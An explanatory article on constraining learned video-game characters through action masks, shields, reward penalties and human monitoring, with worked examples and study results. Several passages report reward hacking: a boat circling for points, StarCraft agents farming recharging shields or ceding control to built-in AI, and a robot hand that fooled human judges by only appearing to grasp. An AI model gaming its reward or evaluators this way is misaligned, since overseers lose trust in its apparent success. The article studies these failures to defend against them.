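# Hard rules, reward penalties and behavioural monitoring for constraining learned non-player game characters

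## How a learned game character picks its actions, and where it can be constrained

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character that software controls, such as an opponent, teammate or bystander. In most games, programmers write its behaviour by hand. In a few, some or all of the behaviour comes from machine learning. The developers set up a training process that produces a function, which turns what the character observes into what it does. Because nobody writes the learned behaviour by hand, the character can move and react in ways that nobody had to specify, but also in ways that nobody wanted, such as ramming a rival's car or driving in circles during a race.

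Developers can constrain a learned character in three ways. They can forbid actions outright with code that overrides the character, lower its score in training whenever it does something unwanted, or record how it plays and have people review whatever looks odd. The best method for a given problem depends a good deal on how the character picks its actions.

### Hand-written and learned characters

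*Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual hand-written methods. A finite state machine is a graph of states, such as patrolling and attacking, with conditions for moving between them. A behaviour tree arranges small tasks under nodes that run them in order or select among them. A planner works backward from a goal, chaining together actions whose effects lead to it. If a character built in any of these ways walks into a wall, a programmer can look for the branch responsible and change it.

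State machines can cause problems when they grow large. Sestini's group works at Electronic Arts (EA), whose football game *EA SPORTS FC 25* controlled its goalkeeper with a state machine that contained a second state machine for positioning. The abrupt switches between states were visible in the keeper's movement, and the system was hard to extend.

A learned character replaces part of that graph with a policy, the function that maps observations to actions. In these games the policy is usually a neural network, which is trained rather than written by hand. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes the designer's job as moving from defining behaviour to defining tasks. When a learned character walks into a wall, the developer has no branch to inspect and has to change what the training rewards, or which situations it covers, and train again.

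### From observation to action

*DeepCrawl*, a small dungeon game for phones, is a good example because Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2019) describe every part of it. The state is the information the policy receives at a given moment, which here is a map of up to 10 by 10 tiles and eleven values such as each fighter's health and weapons. The action is one of 17 options, namely eight moves, eight ranged attacks and drinking a potion. The policy uses the state to compute a probability for each option, and the game draws one at random according to those probabilities. The designers chose this over always taking the most probable action because occasional mistakes keep the enemy beatable and stop it from repeating the same few moves forever.

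After each action, the character receives a numerical reward. *DeepCrawl* deducts 0.01 for every action and a further 0.1 for attempting an impossible move. For a win, it adds 10 multiplied by the share of health the character has left. Over an episode (one run of play from start to finish, here one fight), a character that wins after 20 actions with half its health left receives 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. If four of those actions were attempts at impossible moves, the total is still 4.4, because the reward for winning easily outweighs the penalty.

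Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the next one keeps about 37% of its weight, while at γ = 0.9 it keeps almost none. The choice of γ therefore determines whether a crash ten seconds from now affects how the character steers through the current corner.

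Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. EA's later goalkeeper paper, *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025), shows what a single training step involves. The policy receives 110 numbers that describe the keeper, the ball, the five opponents closest to the goal and four teammates. It outputs three numbers, two for where to move and one for how hard to move. The game plays on for a fraction of a second, and the reward function computes a reward from what happened. The training software stores the state, the action, the reward and the new state as one record. A second network learns from batches of these records to estimate the return that follows a given action in a given state, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with higher estimates more likely. EA's main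 training run repeats this cycle 600,000 times, and the full curriculum takes 18 to 24 hours.

A policy can also learn behaviour by copying demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. In *Towards Interactive Training of Non-Player Characters in Video Games* (Borovikov, Harder and colleagues, 2019), a person took over a character in a shooter for about 40 seconds, after which the model could supply its own attacking moves most of the time. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, can also produce behaviour, mostly for characters that converse. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 42 papers on LLM-based characters.

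### What changes at release

Developers usually freeze the policy before they ship it. The network still turns states into actions on the player's machine or on a server, but it no longer learns from the reward. A penalty can therefore affect a released character only through the changes it made to the policy during training.

The large legged robots that players fight in *ARC Raiders*, a 2025 shooter from Embark Studios, do not learn from those players, although many came to believe they did. PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning* reports a denial from the game's design director. Martin Singh-Blom, who leads Embark's machine-learning research, explained in 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI in Arc Raiders* that when the team sees a robot do something interesting, perhaps in a player's video, it builds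 new training scenarios to encourage that behaviour.

A frozen policy is easier to test than one that keeps changing, but it still meets states that no tester tried. Singh-Blom recalled footage of a leaper, one of the smaller robots, inside a dome that the developers had not known it could enter. They never worked out how it got there. He remarked that with millions of players, one-in-a-million events happen all the time. Even if training makes an unwanted action very unlikely, players may still see it. Suppose the action has a one-in-a-million chance at each decision, and a character makes ten decisions a second. If a million players each spend an hour with that character, they will see the action about 36,000 times in total.

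Correcting a policy after release means more training and a new version. EA aims to do this within hours when players discover a weakness that lets them score at will, and Sestini and colleagues say such a fix takes two to four hours. But the fixes interfere with one another. In the 2025 goalkeeper experiments, Sestini and colleagues retrained the keeper on one situation it handled badly, and its success rate there rose from 28.4% to 77.6%. After they corrected two other situations, its success rate in the first had fallen to 69.0%.

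### Which released games use learned characters

Three current games have learned characters, according to their makers. The longest-running is *Gran Turismo 7*, whose racing opponent GT Sophy learned to drive by reinforcement learning. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), GT Sophy became a permanent feature in November 2023. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 with support for well over 500 cars, and version 3.0 arrived in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on. EA (2026) describes learned goalkeeper positioning in the football game *EA SPORTS FC 26* and says its Frostbite engine runs the trained model during play. Singh-Blom (2026) said in *Learning to Move*, a Game Developers Conference talk, that the enemies in Embark's *ARC Raiders* learned to walk, run and stumble by reinforcement learning.

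The learned part of a game character is often smaller than the publicity suggests. GT Sophy controls the whole car, but in *ARC Raiders* learning covers only locomotion. A behaviour tree sends the robot forward, and the policy controls whether it goes over or around a box in its way. Similarly, EA's goalkeeper policy sets where the keeper stands, while the surrounding state machine controls when to switch to saving a shot. This division limits what can go wrong, because a policy that outputs only positions cannot choose any other kind of action.

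Beyond these titles, the practice is still rare. For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 people who make game characters. Those at studios commonly used state machines, behaviour trees and similar tools, while those working with machine learning were in industrial research labs, where employers expected demonstrations rather than products. Several games have used the technique since then. Sestini and colleagues list *Naruto Mobile* and *Arena Breakout* alongside GT Sophy, but describe the technique as not widely employed. In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games*, Liu, Cann and colleagues (2025) of the chip maker AMD call its adoption in commercial games slow. Neither paper gives a count of games, so these are the impressions of people in the trade, but their pessimism is easier to believe because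 they have an interest in seeing the technique spread.

AMD's own experiment suggests one reason. Liu's team built the same shooter character three ways and tested each against an aggressive opponent. A pure behaviour tree won 59% of its fights, a tree with learned skills won 53%, and a single learned policy won 41%. With ten characters in the scene, the game ran at about 156 frames per second using the pure behaviour tree, 101 using the tree with learned skills, and 116 using the single policy, although the team had skipped some obvious optimisations. Learned characters can beat hand-written ones. EA's learned goalkeeper saved 54% of an experienced player's shots, while the built-in one saved 48%. But learned characters take a lot of work to build. Embark needed five to ten people for several years and nearly cut the system more than once.

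### The reward as written

So far the developers have been getting what they trained for. Cases are harder when the code and the training both work but the behaviour is still wrong.

The standard example of an agent exploiting its reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an experiment with the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that earning a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

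Nothing in this experiment malfunctioned. The score gave no direct credit for progress around the course, while the lagoon offered points for as long as the boat kept circling, so circling earned a higher return than racing. This is reward hacking, which means collecting high reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. The boat was not cheating deliberately, because it had no notion of a race. A better algorithm would not have solved the problem, because it would have been better at finding the lagoon.

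For this boat, OpenAI should surely have written a better reward. Google DeepMind (2020) identified the target points as a shaping reward, a bonus that designers give along the way to make a task easier to learn, and pointed out that such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. Writing a safe reward is harder in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper, calls a written reward and its designers' intended objective unhackable if raising the return on one can never lower it on the other. Across all policies that choose actions with probabilities, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives the character nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of candidate policies is finite, but a developer has no general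 assurance that a sensible-looking reward is safe to maximise.

Reward hacking may not be visible in the training curve either, because returns rise just as they do when training succeeds. One designer whom Jacob and colleagues interviewed had learned to treat suspiciously high returns as a warning sign.

### Where developers can step in

The loop from state to action to reward leaves three openings.

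A developer can place a hard rule between the policy's choice of an action and its execution. The rule is code outside the policy that stops a forbidden action from taking effect. To write it, the developer must know in advance which actions are unacceptable in which states, precisely enough for software to check in time. A rule against driving the wrong way would have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, but only if someone had anticipated wrong-way driving before the race.

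A developer can also constrain the character through its training objective, by adding either a reward penalty, which deducts reward for each violation, or a constraint, which limits how often violations may occur. The developer must be able to define the violation as an event that software can detect, and must know either how large the deduction should be or how often to tolerate the violation. If OpenAI had deducted points for every collision, circling the lagoon would have earned its boat fewer points. The boat would have lost points there only if the deductions outweighed the value of the three targets. In *DeepCrawl*, the reward for winning similarly outweighs the penalty for impossible moves.

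Monitoring comes last, because it needs behaviour to observe. It requires the least foresight, but it does require a record of normal play and people with time to examine departures from it. Someone comparing the boat with human racers would have noticed its high score and lack of finished laps without having predicted what it would do in the lagoon. However, monitoring detects a behaviour only after it has happened, and in a released game a player may have seen it first.

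## Writing down what the character must not do

Designers usually start with a wish in ordinary language, such as "the guard shouldn't pester people". Software cannot check a wish. It needs a test, meaning a piece of code that examines the game at a given step and returns yes or no. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wrote several such tests for a character that has to cross an arena to reach a goal. They wanted it to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each of these requirements combines an event that the game can recognise with a figure for how often it may or should happen. (In constrained training, the yes-or-no test goes by the name of indicator function.)

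Developers choose the event mostly according to what the game can detect, and the frequency they choose largely determines which method they can use.

### What developers say about control

The interviews by Jacob and colleagues are the most direct evidence of what the people who make game characters want to control. Of the 17 participants, seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. The researchers recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others. They asked each one about workflows, difficulties, tools and machine learning, and recorded over 21 hours of audio. They labelled passages that described a difficulty and grouped the labels into themes.

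Seven participants stressed the designer's control over characters. The most detailed complaint came from a designer who worked with behaviour trees. Engineers at the designer's studio wrote most of the behaviour as blocks of code, and one of the few changes the designer could make alone was to reorder the blocks. So designers lacked control before machine learning arrived, although a designer who used reinforcement learning said the technique also came between the designer and the game.

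Other participants explained why unwanted behaviour is hard to define. One engineer's team used to run simple automatic checks, such as whether a character had jumped at all since the game started, but found them infeasible for a more open-ended game. A designer warned that professional testers may mistake unusual but desirable behaviour for a bug. In another game, the developers put a large boss monster on a map built for small creatures. It could not reach the player and just stood there looking stupid, which presumably nobody had thought to rule out beforehand. The developers then added a special script to make it back away and lure the player out.

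The sample was small, the participants partly chose one another, and the interviews predate the learned characters in *Gran Turismo 7*, *ARC Raiders* and *EA SPORTS FC 26*. Later work suggests the same conclusion. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) argue in *Acting with Style* that designers need to specify how a character achieves its goal as well as the goal itself. *Towards Informed Design and Validation Assistance in Computer Games Using Imitation Learning* (2022) reports that a user study with professional designers from different studios found a gap between published techniques and what the industry uses. However, the study concerned level-testing agents, which players never meet. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as often too rigid to meet design constraints. At EA, Sestini and colleagues list designers'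 control over the final behaviour as a requirement, and know of no existing work that gives designers a tool for this kind of control over the characters in a finished game.

### Four kinds of unwanted behaviour

Unwanted actions, such as firing a weapon in a safe zone, are the easiest violations to test for. The game engine, the software that runs the game's world, has the character's position and the action the policy has chosen, so it can check both against the rule before the action is carried out. People still have to draw the zone and decide what counts as firing. If a character outside the zone throws a grenade into it, a test that checks only where the character is standing will miss the violation.

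Standing in lava is an unwanted state. The engine can check the ground under the character at every step, but the policy has no "enter lava" action. Stepping forward is harmless in most places but disastrous at the edge of the lava, and an explosion can throw the character in regardless of the action it chose. Code that prevents violations therefore has to predict where each action leads, whereas code that only counts them can check the state afterwards. Many states also need a threshold that only a designer can supply, such as the distance at which a companion is too close to the player, even though the engine can measure that distance precisely.

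Some outcomes develop over many steps, each of which may be harmless on its own. Suppose a companion follows the player into a narrow dead end and blocks the way out. The engine can detect this by searching for a walkable route from the player to the exit and finding none, but it is much harder to work out which of the last 200 steps was the mistake. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a similar case from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use them. Hiders were allowed to push ramps, so banning that action would have ruled out legitimate play as well. For the trapped player, people have to decide how long counts as trapped and whether trapping is wrong at all, since an enemy that corners the player may be behaving as intended.

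The last kind is a breach of a norm that depends on context, such as causing a collision rather than being hit. The engine records the contact, the speeds and the directions, but these can be much the same whichever character was to blame. This is why stewards have to judge fault in motor racing.

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) chose four tasks in the building game *Minecraft* because they expected reward functions for them to be hard to write. Entrants received a short description in English and no reward function. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), one task was to corral animals without disrupting a village. A program could count the broken fences, but people could disagree about whether the animals' arrival disrupted the village.

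People are often better at recognising such breaches than at defining them. Aytemiz and colleagues therefore show designers short clips of a character and ask them to pick those with more of the desired style and no "fantasy-breaking" actions. Their software turns the choices into an additional reward. Each choice supplies only one bit of information, so designers may have to make many. Human judges can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand, trained on people's judgements of video clips, that learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers had to add visual cues to help the judges estimate depth.

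### How often is too often

"Never" and "in under 1% of steps" may sound like a strict and a relaxed version of the same rule, but they are different specifications. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a limit. Three of them cover most of what a game designer is likely to want. Let cₜ be 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 otherwise, and let an episode have T steps. Leaving out discounting, the three limits are:

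- **On average:** E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d, so the expected number of violations per episode is at most d.
- **Ever:** P(cₜ = 1 for at least one t) ≤ p, so at most a share p of episodes contains any violation.
- **Never:** P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t.

"Under 1% of steps" limits the average. If a character makes ten decisions a second, a ten-minute episode has 6,000 steps, so the character must average fewer than 60 violations per episode. A character that spends almost six seconds in lava every episode meets this limit. So does one that avoids lava for nine episodes and then spends almost a minute there in the tenth. Both would fail if the limit were lava in at most 5% of episodes.

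A low violation rate per step can still produce frequent violations. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 30 seconds (300 steps) is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Keeping violations to at most 1% of episodes requires a much lower rate. Wachi and colleagues point out that the probability of any violation in an episode is never greater than the expected number of violations. An average of 0.01 violations per episode is therefore enough, which for a 6,000-step episode means one violation per 600,000 steps. This target can be stricter than necessary, because an episode with 50 violations counts 50 times in the average but only once among the episodes with violations.

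These limits call for different tools. Training can estimate an average from the play it collects and adjust the policy to keep that average within the limit. Wachi and colleagues say limits on an average are popular because they have the same mathematical structure as the expected return. A limit on the chance of any violation is much harder to train for directly, so most methods approximate it. "Never" has to hold in every situation, including those that did not come up in training, and a policy that draws its actions at random usually gives even bad ones a small chance. A developer who means "never" therefore needs a hard rule, which is possible only if software can recognise the violation before it happens. For a single action, that may take one line of code. For a state or a later outcome, the code also has to predict what the game will do next. Nobody can yet enforce "never" for a norm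 that needs human judgement.

### A worked example: the town guard

One invented example is a town guard who patrols one district of a fantasy city. A learned policy chooses the guard's action at each step, ten times a second, including where to walk and whom to attack. The designers have three rules: the guard must never attack civilians, it must stay in its district for 99% of steps, and it should not get in players' way.

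The rule about civilians should be a hard rule, because each action the policy chooses includes a target, the game already labels its civilians, and the designers will not tolerate a single attack. Code can remove civilians from the available targets before the policy chooses. A reward penalty would only make attacks rare, and with a million players, some would still happen. The designers must decide who counts as a civilian, for example whether a baker who draws a knife still does. The rule also covers only the guard's chosen target, so it would not stop the guard from shooting at a thief and hitting the baker by accident. The designers can write another rule to prevent this, or replace the guard's ranged weapon with a sword.

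A constraint in training suits the rule that the guard must stay in the district, because the engine can easily check whether the guard is inside the boundary and the designers have allowed some time outside for chasing a thief across a bridge. A hard rule would stop the guard at the boundary even with the thief a metre away. A hand-set penalty could work, but the designers would have to guess how many points to deduct for each step outside, whereas they already know how often they will accept one. They should still check what the limit means in play, since one percent of a ten-minute episode is six seconds, which is a short chase. Because the limit applies to the average, the guard can spend a minute outside in one episode if it stays inside for the next nine. This is probably what these designers want, though it would be a poor way to keep a character out of lava.

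Designers who want a guard to stay out of players' way need to monitor it, at least at first. The game can record every time a player bumps into the guard or turns back from a doorway where it is standing. But a guard should block a wanted thief at the treasury door, and the recorded positions may look just like those of a guard blocking a customer outside a shop. People therefore have to review the recordings and decide which cases are bad. If most of the bad cases involve shop doorways, the designers can define standing in one for more than three seconds as a violation and penalise it in training. They would still need reviewers to catch other kinds of obstruction.

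### Omitted behaviour and mistaken proxies

A list of rules can fail because it leaves out a behaviour that nobody imagined. It can also fail because a test or reward measures a proxy, something easier to detect than what the designers care about, and the proxy stops matching what they care about. Researchers have run into both problems in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which learned agents control individual units in small battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

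Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, described the omission to Dharna and colleagues. In early experiments, rewards rose and training seemed to be going well. But when the team looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the learned policies command the units. Outside it, *StarCraft II*'s built-in AI took over and fought quite competently. The researchers had assumed that the agents would do their own fighting, but had set no rule requiring it. A more faithful reward would probably not have helped, because these experiments used no intermediate rewards and the agents' side really was winning. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene.

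The proxy error came from the benchmark's default reward. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) states that the overall goal is the highest possible win rate, but the default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemies. Damage is usually a good sign in a battle, but the Protoss, one of the game's factions, have shields that recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that agents that could have killed Protoss enemies instead let their shields recharge and then damaged them again.

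*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this happening during training. The agents controlled three ranged units against five melee units and won almost every battle after a short period of training. Later they discovered that they could earn more reward by keeping an enemy alive. The average return rose quickly, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the agents were still improving, but the win rate fell and became unstable.

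To fix a proxy error, developers generally have to change what they reward or measure, whereas to fix an omission they have to add the missing rule or make the behaviour impossible in the game. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. If the StarCraft team had penalised agents for handing over control, the same behaviour would have counted as a problem with the reward.

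The town guard could fail in both ways. It could stand in a locked cellar all day, where it would attack nobody, stay in its district and block no players. Besides listing what it must not do, its designers need to reward it for patrolling. They could also make a proxy error by replacing the reviewers with a penalty for every contact between the guard and a player. The guard might then learn to run away whenever a player approached. Or it might keep standing in shop doorways, and the test would record no violation if players stopped before touching it.

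## Blocking forbidden actions with masks and shields

The town guard's designers want a hard rule against attacking civilians. The two main forms of hard rule are action masks and shields. An action mask removes certain actions from the policy's options in the current state. A shield uses a model of the game to block actions that could lead to a violation later. A mask is enough to stop the guard from swinging its sword at a baker, but keeping a character out of lava usually requires a shield.

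If nobody can write a test that the software can run before the character acts, a classifier trained on human interventions can block forbidden actions instead, although it will make mistakes.

### How an action mask works

A policy network first gives every action a score, or logit, which can be any number. A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(lₙ))

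Here lᵢ is the score of action i, pᵢ is its probability and n is the number of actions. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with a score of 1. Softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25. If the third action is not allowed in the current state, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Because exp(−100,000,000) is practically zero, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The game still draws an action as usual, but never the third.

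The mask also affects what the policy learns. Huang and Ontañón study policy gradient methods, which adjust the network so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The gradient contains one number for each score, which gives the direction and size of its change. Suppose the policy draws the first action and receives a return of 1. The gradient is then 1 − p for that action's score and −p for each of the others, where p is the probability of the action in question. Without a mask, the gradient is 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, it is 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked action's entry is zero because the mask overwrites its score, so changing that score would have no effect.

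A network can be trained on action probabilities that a mask outside the network has altered. The theorem behind these methods only requires the probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters, which roughly means that they change smoothly as training adjusts the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score as it is or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The network and the mask together therefore count as an ordinary policy, and the update is a valid gradient for that policy. It is not the gradient for the network alone, which matters if anyone removes the mask.

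Masks need a list of separate actions. The 17 actions in *DeepCrawl* are easy to mask, but EA's goalkeeper policy outputs three continuous numbers, so it has no such list. For a character like this, code can replace a forbidden output with a permitted one. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) describes two possible replacements, a fixed default action or the permitted action closest to the policy's original output.

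### Masks and penalties in microRTS

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS (microRTS), a simplified strategy game for research. The agent had to harvest resources, and it received a reward of 1 each time a worker picked up a resource or brought one back to base. An episode lasted at most 200 steps. They trained agents for 500,000 steps on each of four square maps and repeated every run with four random seeds.

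An action in this game has eight parts, including the location of the unit to command, the type of command, its direction and the location to attack. The agent usually has only two units to command, its base and one worker. A random guess at the location finds one of them 12.5% of the time on the 4×4 map, but only 0.35% on the 24×24 map. The mask covered only the choice of unit and target, so the agent could still give a valid unit a command that made no sense. Other agents had no mask and instead lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 points for each invalid action.

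The average returns at the end of training were as follows. The penalty column gives the best result among the four penalty sizes.

| Map | Penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training | Naive mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

Masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map, using 8.7% of the training steps on the smallest map and 18.4% on the largest. Penalised agents matched them only on the smallest map, and only with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 0.1 gave an average return of 30 there, which is what three successful runs and one complete failure would produce. With a penalty of 1, agents learned to stop choosing invalid units but harvested nothing, so their return was zero.

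Penalised agents struggled partly because they were slow to find any reward. On the 10×10 map, they took between 7,850 and 17,150 steps to receive their first reward, while masked agents took about 250. But on the 16×16 map, penalised agents found their first reward after roughly 2,000 steps and still finished with a return of at most 1, so finding one resource evidently did not teach them to harvest more.

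This is strong evidence for masking actions that the game would reject anyway, but weaker evidence for masking actions that the game allows but the designers don't want. On the largest microRTS map, more than 99% of random choices of unit are invalid. The town guard may have only one forbidden target among dozens of useful actions, so it could still learn its job if it were penalised for attacking the baker. The designers would mask that attack because they cannot accept even a rare one.

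The table's last column shows the results of naive masking, an incorrect method that draws actions from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones. In the four-action example, the gradient would again be 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, so training would change the score of an action that the policy could not draw. Naive masking gave the best result on the smallest map, because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side. But on every map, each update changed the policy much more than with a correct mask, and on the largest map the agents took 49% of training to reach a return of 40.

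The difference is clearer in a harder task. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 300 million steps to play whole matches, which involve building an army and destroying the opponent. They found that correct masking clearly outperformed naive masking. They attribute the naive version to the software of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, so a developer could easily copy the mistake. Masking only the type of command made little difference, but also masking the command's details improved play considerably. Their best agent, which used the full mask, won 91% of its test matches against a pool of 13 bots.

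### Shields look further ahead

This kind of mask uses the current state and a list of actions forbidden in that state. It works for preventing attacks on civilians, but works badly for keeping a car from driving off a cliff. By the time the next action would take the car over the edge, braking may no longer help, so the code has to intervene while the car can still avoid the fall.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute such interventions automatically from a rule and a model of how the game can develop. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of steps, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The model may leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must include everything relevant that could happen.

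The town guard can illustrate the calculation. Suppose its district has a canal with a drawbridge five tiles long. Number the bridge tiles 1 to 5, with the west bank as tile 0 and the east bank as tile 6. At each step the guard moves one tile or waits. A bell may ring at any time, after which the guard has two moves before the bridge opens. The designers' rule is that the guard must never be on the bridge while it is open:

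G ¬(bridge open ∧ guard on bridge)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The software works backward from the violation. When the bridge is open, standing on any of its five tiles is a violation. With one move left, the guard can step off only from tiles 1 and 5. With two moves left, it can get off from any tile except 3. Because the bell may ring at any time, tile 3 is unsafe even before it rings.

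The remaining states form the winning region, from which the guard can still avoid a violation whatever else happens. The shield permits only actions certain to keep the guard inside this region. Here it blocks the step onto tile 3 from either side, so the guard never breaks the rule but also never crosses the bridge. A mask that only checked whether the next tile was currently safe would have let the guard walk to the middle, where it could not avoid a violation if the bell rang.

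If the designers change the warning to three moves, the guard can escape from every tile, so it can cross freely until the bell rings. After that, the shield blocks only actions that would be fatal. On tile 3 with three moves left, the guard may go either way but may not wait. On tile 2 with two moves left, it may only go west.

An example by Alshiekh and colleagues shows that a shield can enforce limits that nobody wrote down. A controller must keep a 100-litre water tank from overflowing or running dry, and after opening or closing the inlet valve, it must wait at least three seconds before changing it again. Up to two litres a second can flow in. From these facts, the software calculates that the controller must not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Combining the requirements with a model of the tank gave 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

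Shields get harder to compute as more things interact. The model of the bridge with a three-move warning needs only 35 states, because the guard has seven possible positions and the bell and bridge have five stages. With two guards who could block each other's way, it would need 245 states, and with ten, about 1.4 billion. Designers can avoid this growth by leaving out interactions that do not affect the rule, for example by letting guards walk through one another on the bridge.

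### Placing the shield before or after the choice

A shield can act before the policy chooses by giving it a list of safe actions, which in effect makes the shield a mask calculated by looking ahead. It can also act after the policy chooses, replacing the action only if it is unsafe. This second arrangement works with a policy that is already trained, so it is useful to a developer who discovers a problem shortly before release.

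A replacement action may suit the character badly. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore have the policy rank actions, and the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one. If the guard's first choice is to step onto tile 3 and its second is to turn back, the shield blocks the step and the guard turns back. Without a ranking, the shield might repeatedly make the guard wait at the edge of tile 2, and to players it would appear stuck for no visible reason.

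Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. In the driving simulation, the agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of the run, while the agent with a shield never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, a submarine collects divers and has to surface before it runs out of oxygen. The shield made the submarine surface in time and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers. It prevented every violation and left the agent's performance unchanged.

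The *Seaquest* test is the closest to a commercial game. The policy received only images of the screen, but the shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A game studio can likewise read the game's state from its engine, whereas a robot's builder has to estimate the robot's surroundings from sensors. However, all five environments were small or had simple rules, so the experiments do not show how well shields would work in a large game with many players.

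### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give more detailed figures on how much a hard rule reduces performance in a game. In their version of *Pac-Man*, a learned policy steers Pac-Man through a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" rule that forbids eating either ghost and a "vegetarian" rule that forbids eating only the blue one.

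A program called a normative supervisor enforces the rule. At each step, it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and a list of possible moves. It translates these into a logic of obligations and prohibitions, and a theorem prover works out which moves the rule forbids. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within one cell of where Pac-Man would arrive. Because the ghosts move unpredictably, this test blocks some moves that would have been harmless. The policy then picks the remaining move with the highest estimated return.

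The researchers trained two policies without any such rule. The "hungry" policy learned to eat scared ghosts, and the "safe" policy learned to avoid all ghosts. Each row of the table covers 100 games.

| Policy and rule | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no rule | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
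| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian with added rule | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Safe, no rule | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The vegan rule stopped the hungry policy from eating ghosts without retraining. The policy's average score fell by about 292 points, less than the roughly 340 points a game it had been earning from ghosts, so the rule did not seem to harm the rest of its play. Wins rose from 87% to 92%, but that difference could be chance in batches of 100 games.

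The zero in the vegan row may also understate the true violation rate. A character that broke the rule in 3% of games would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of playing 100 games without a violation. The safe policy ate three ghosts in 100 games under the same vegan rule. The researchers also expected fairly regular violations, because Pac-Man can get trapped between two scared ghosts.

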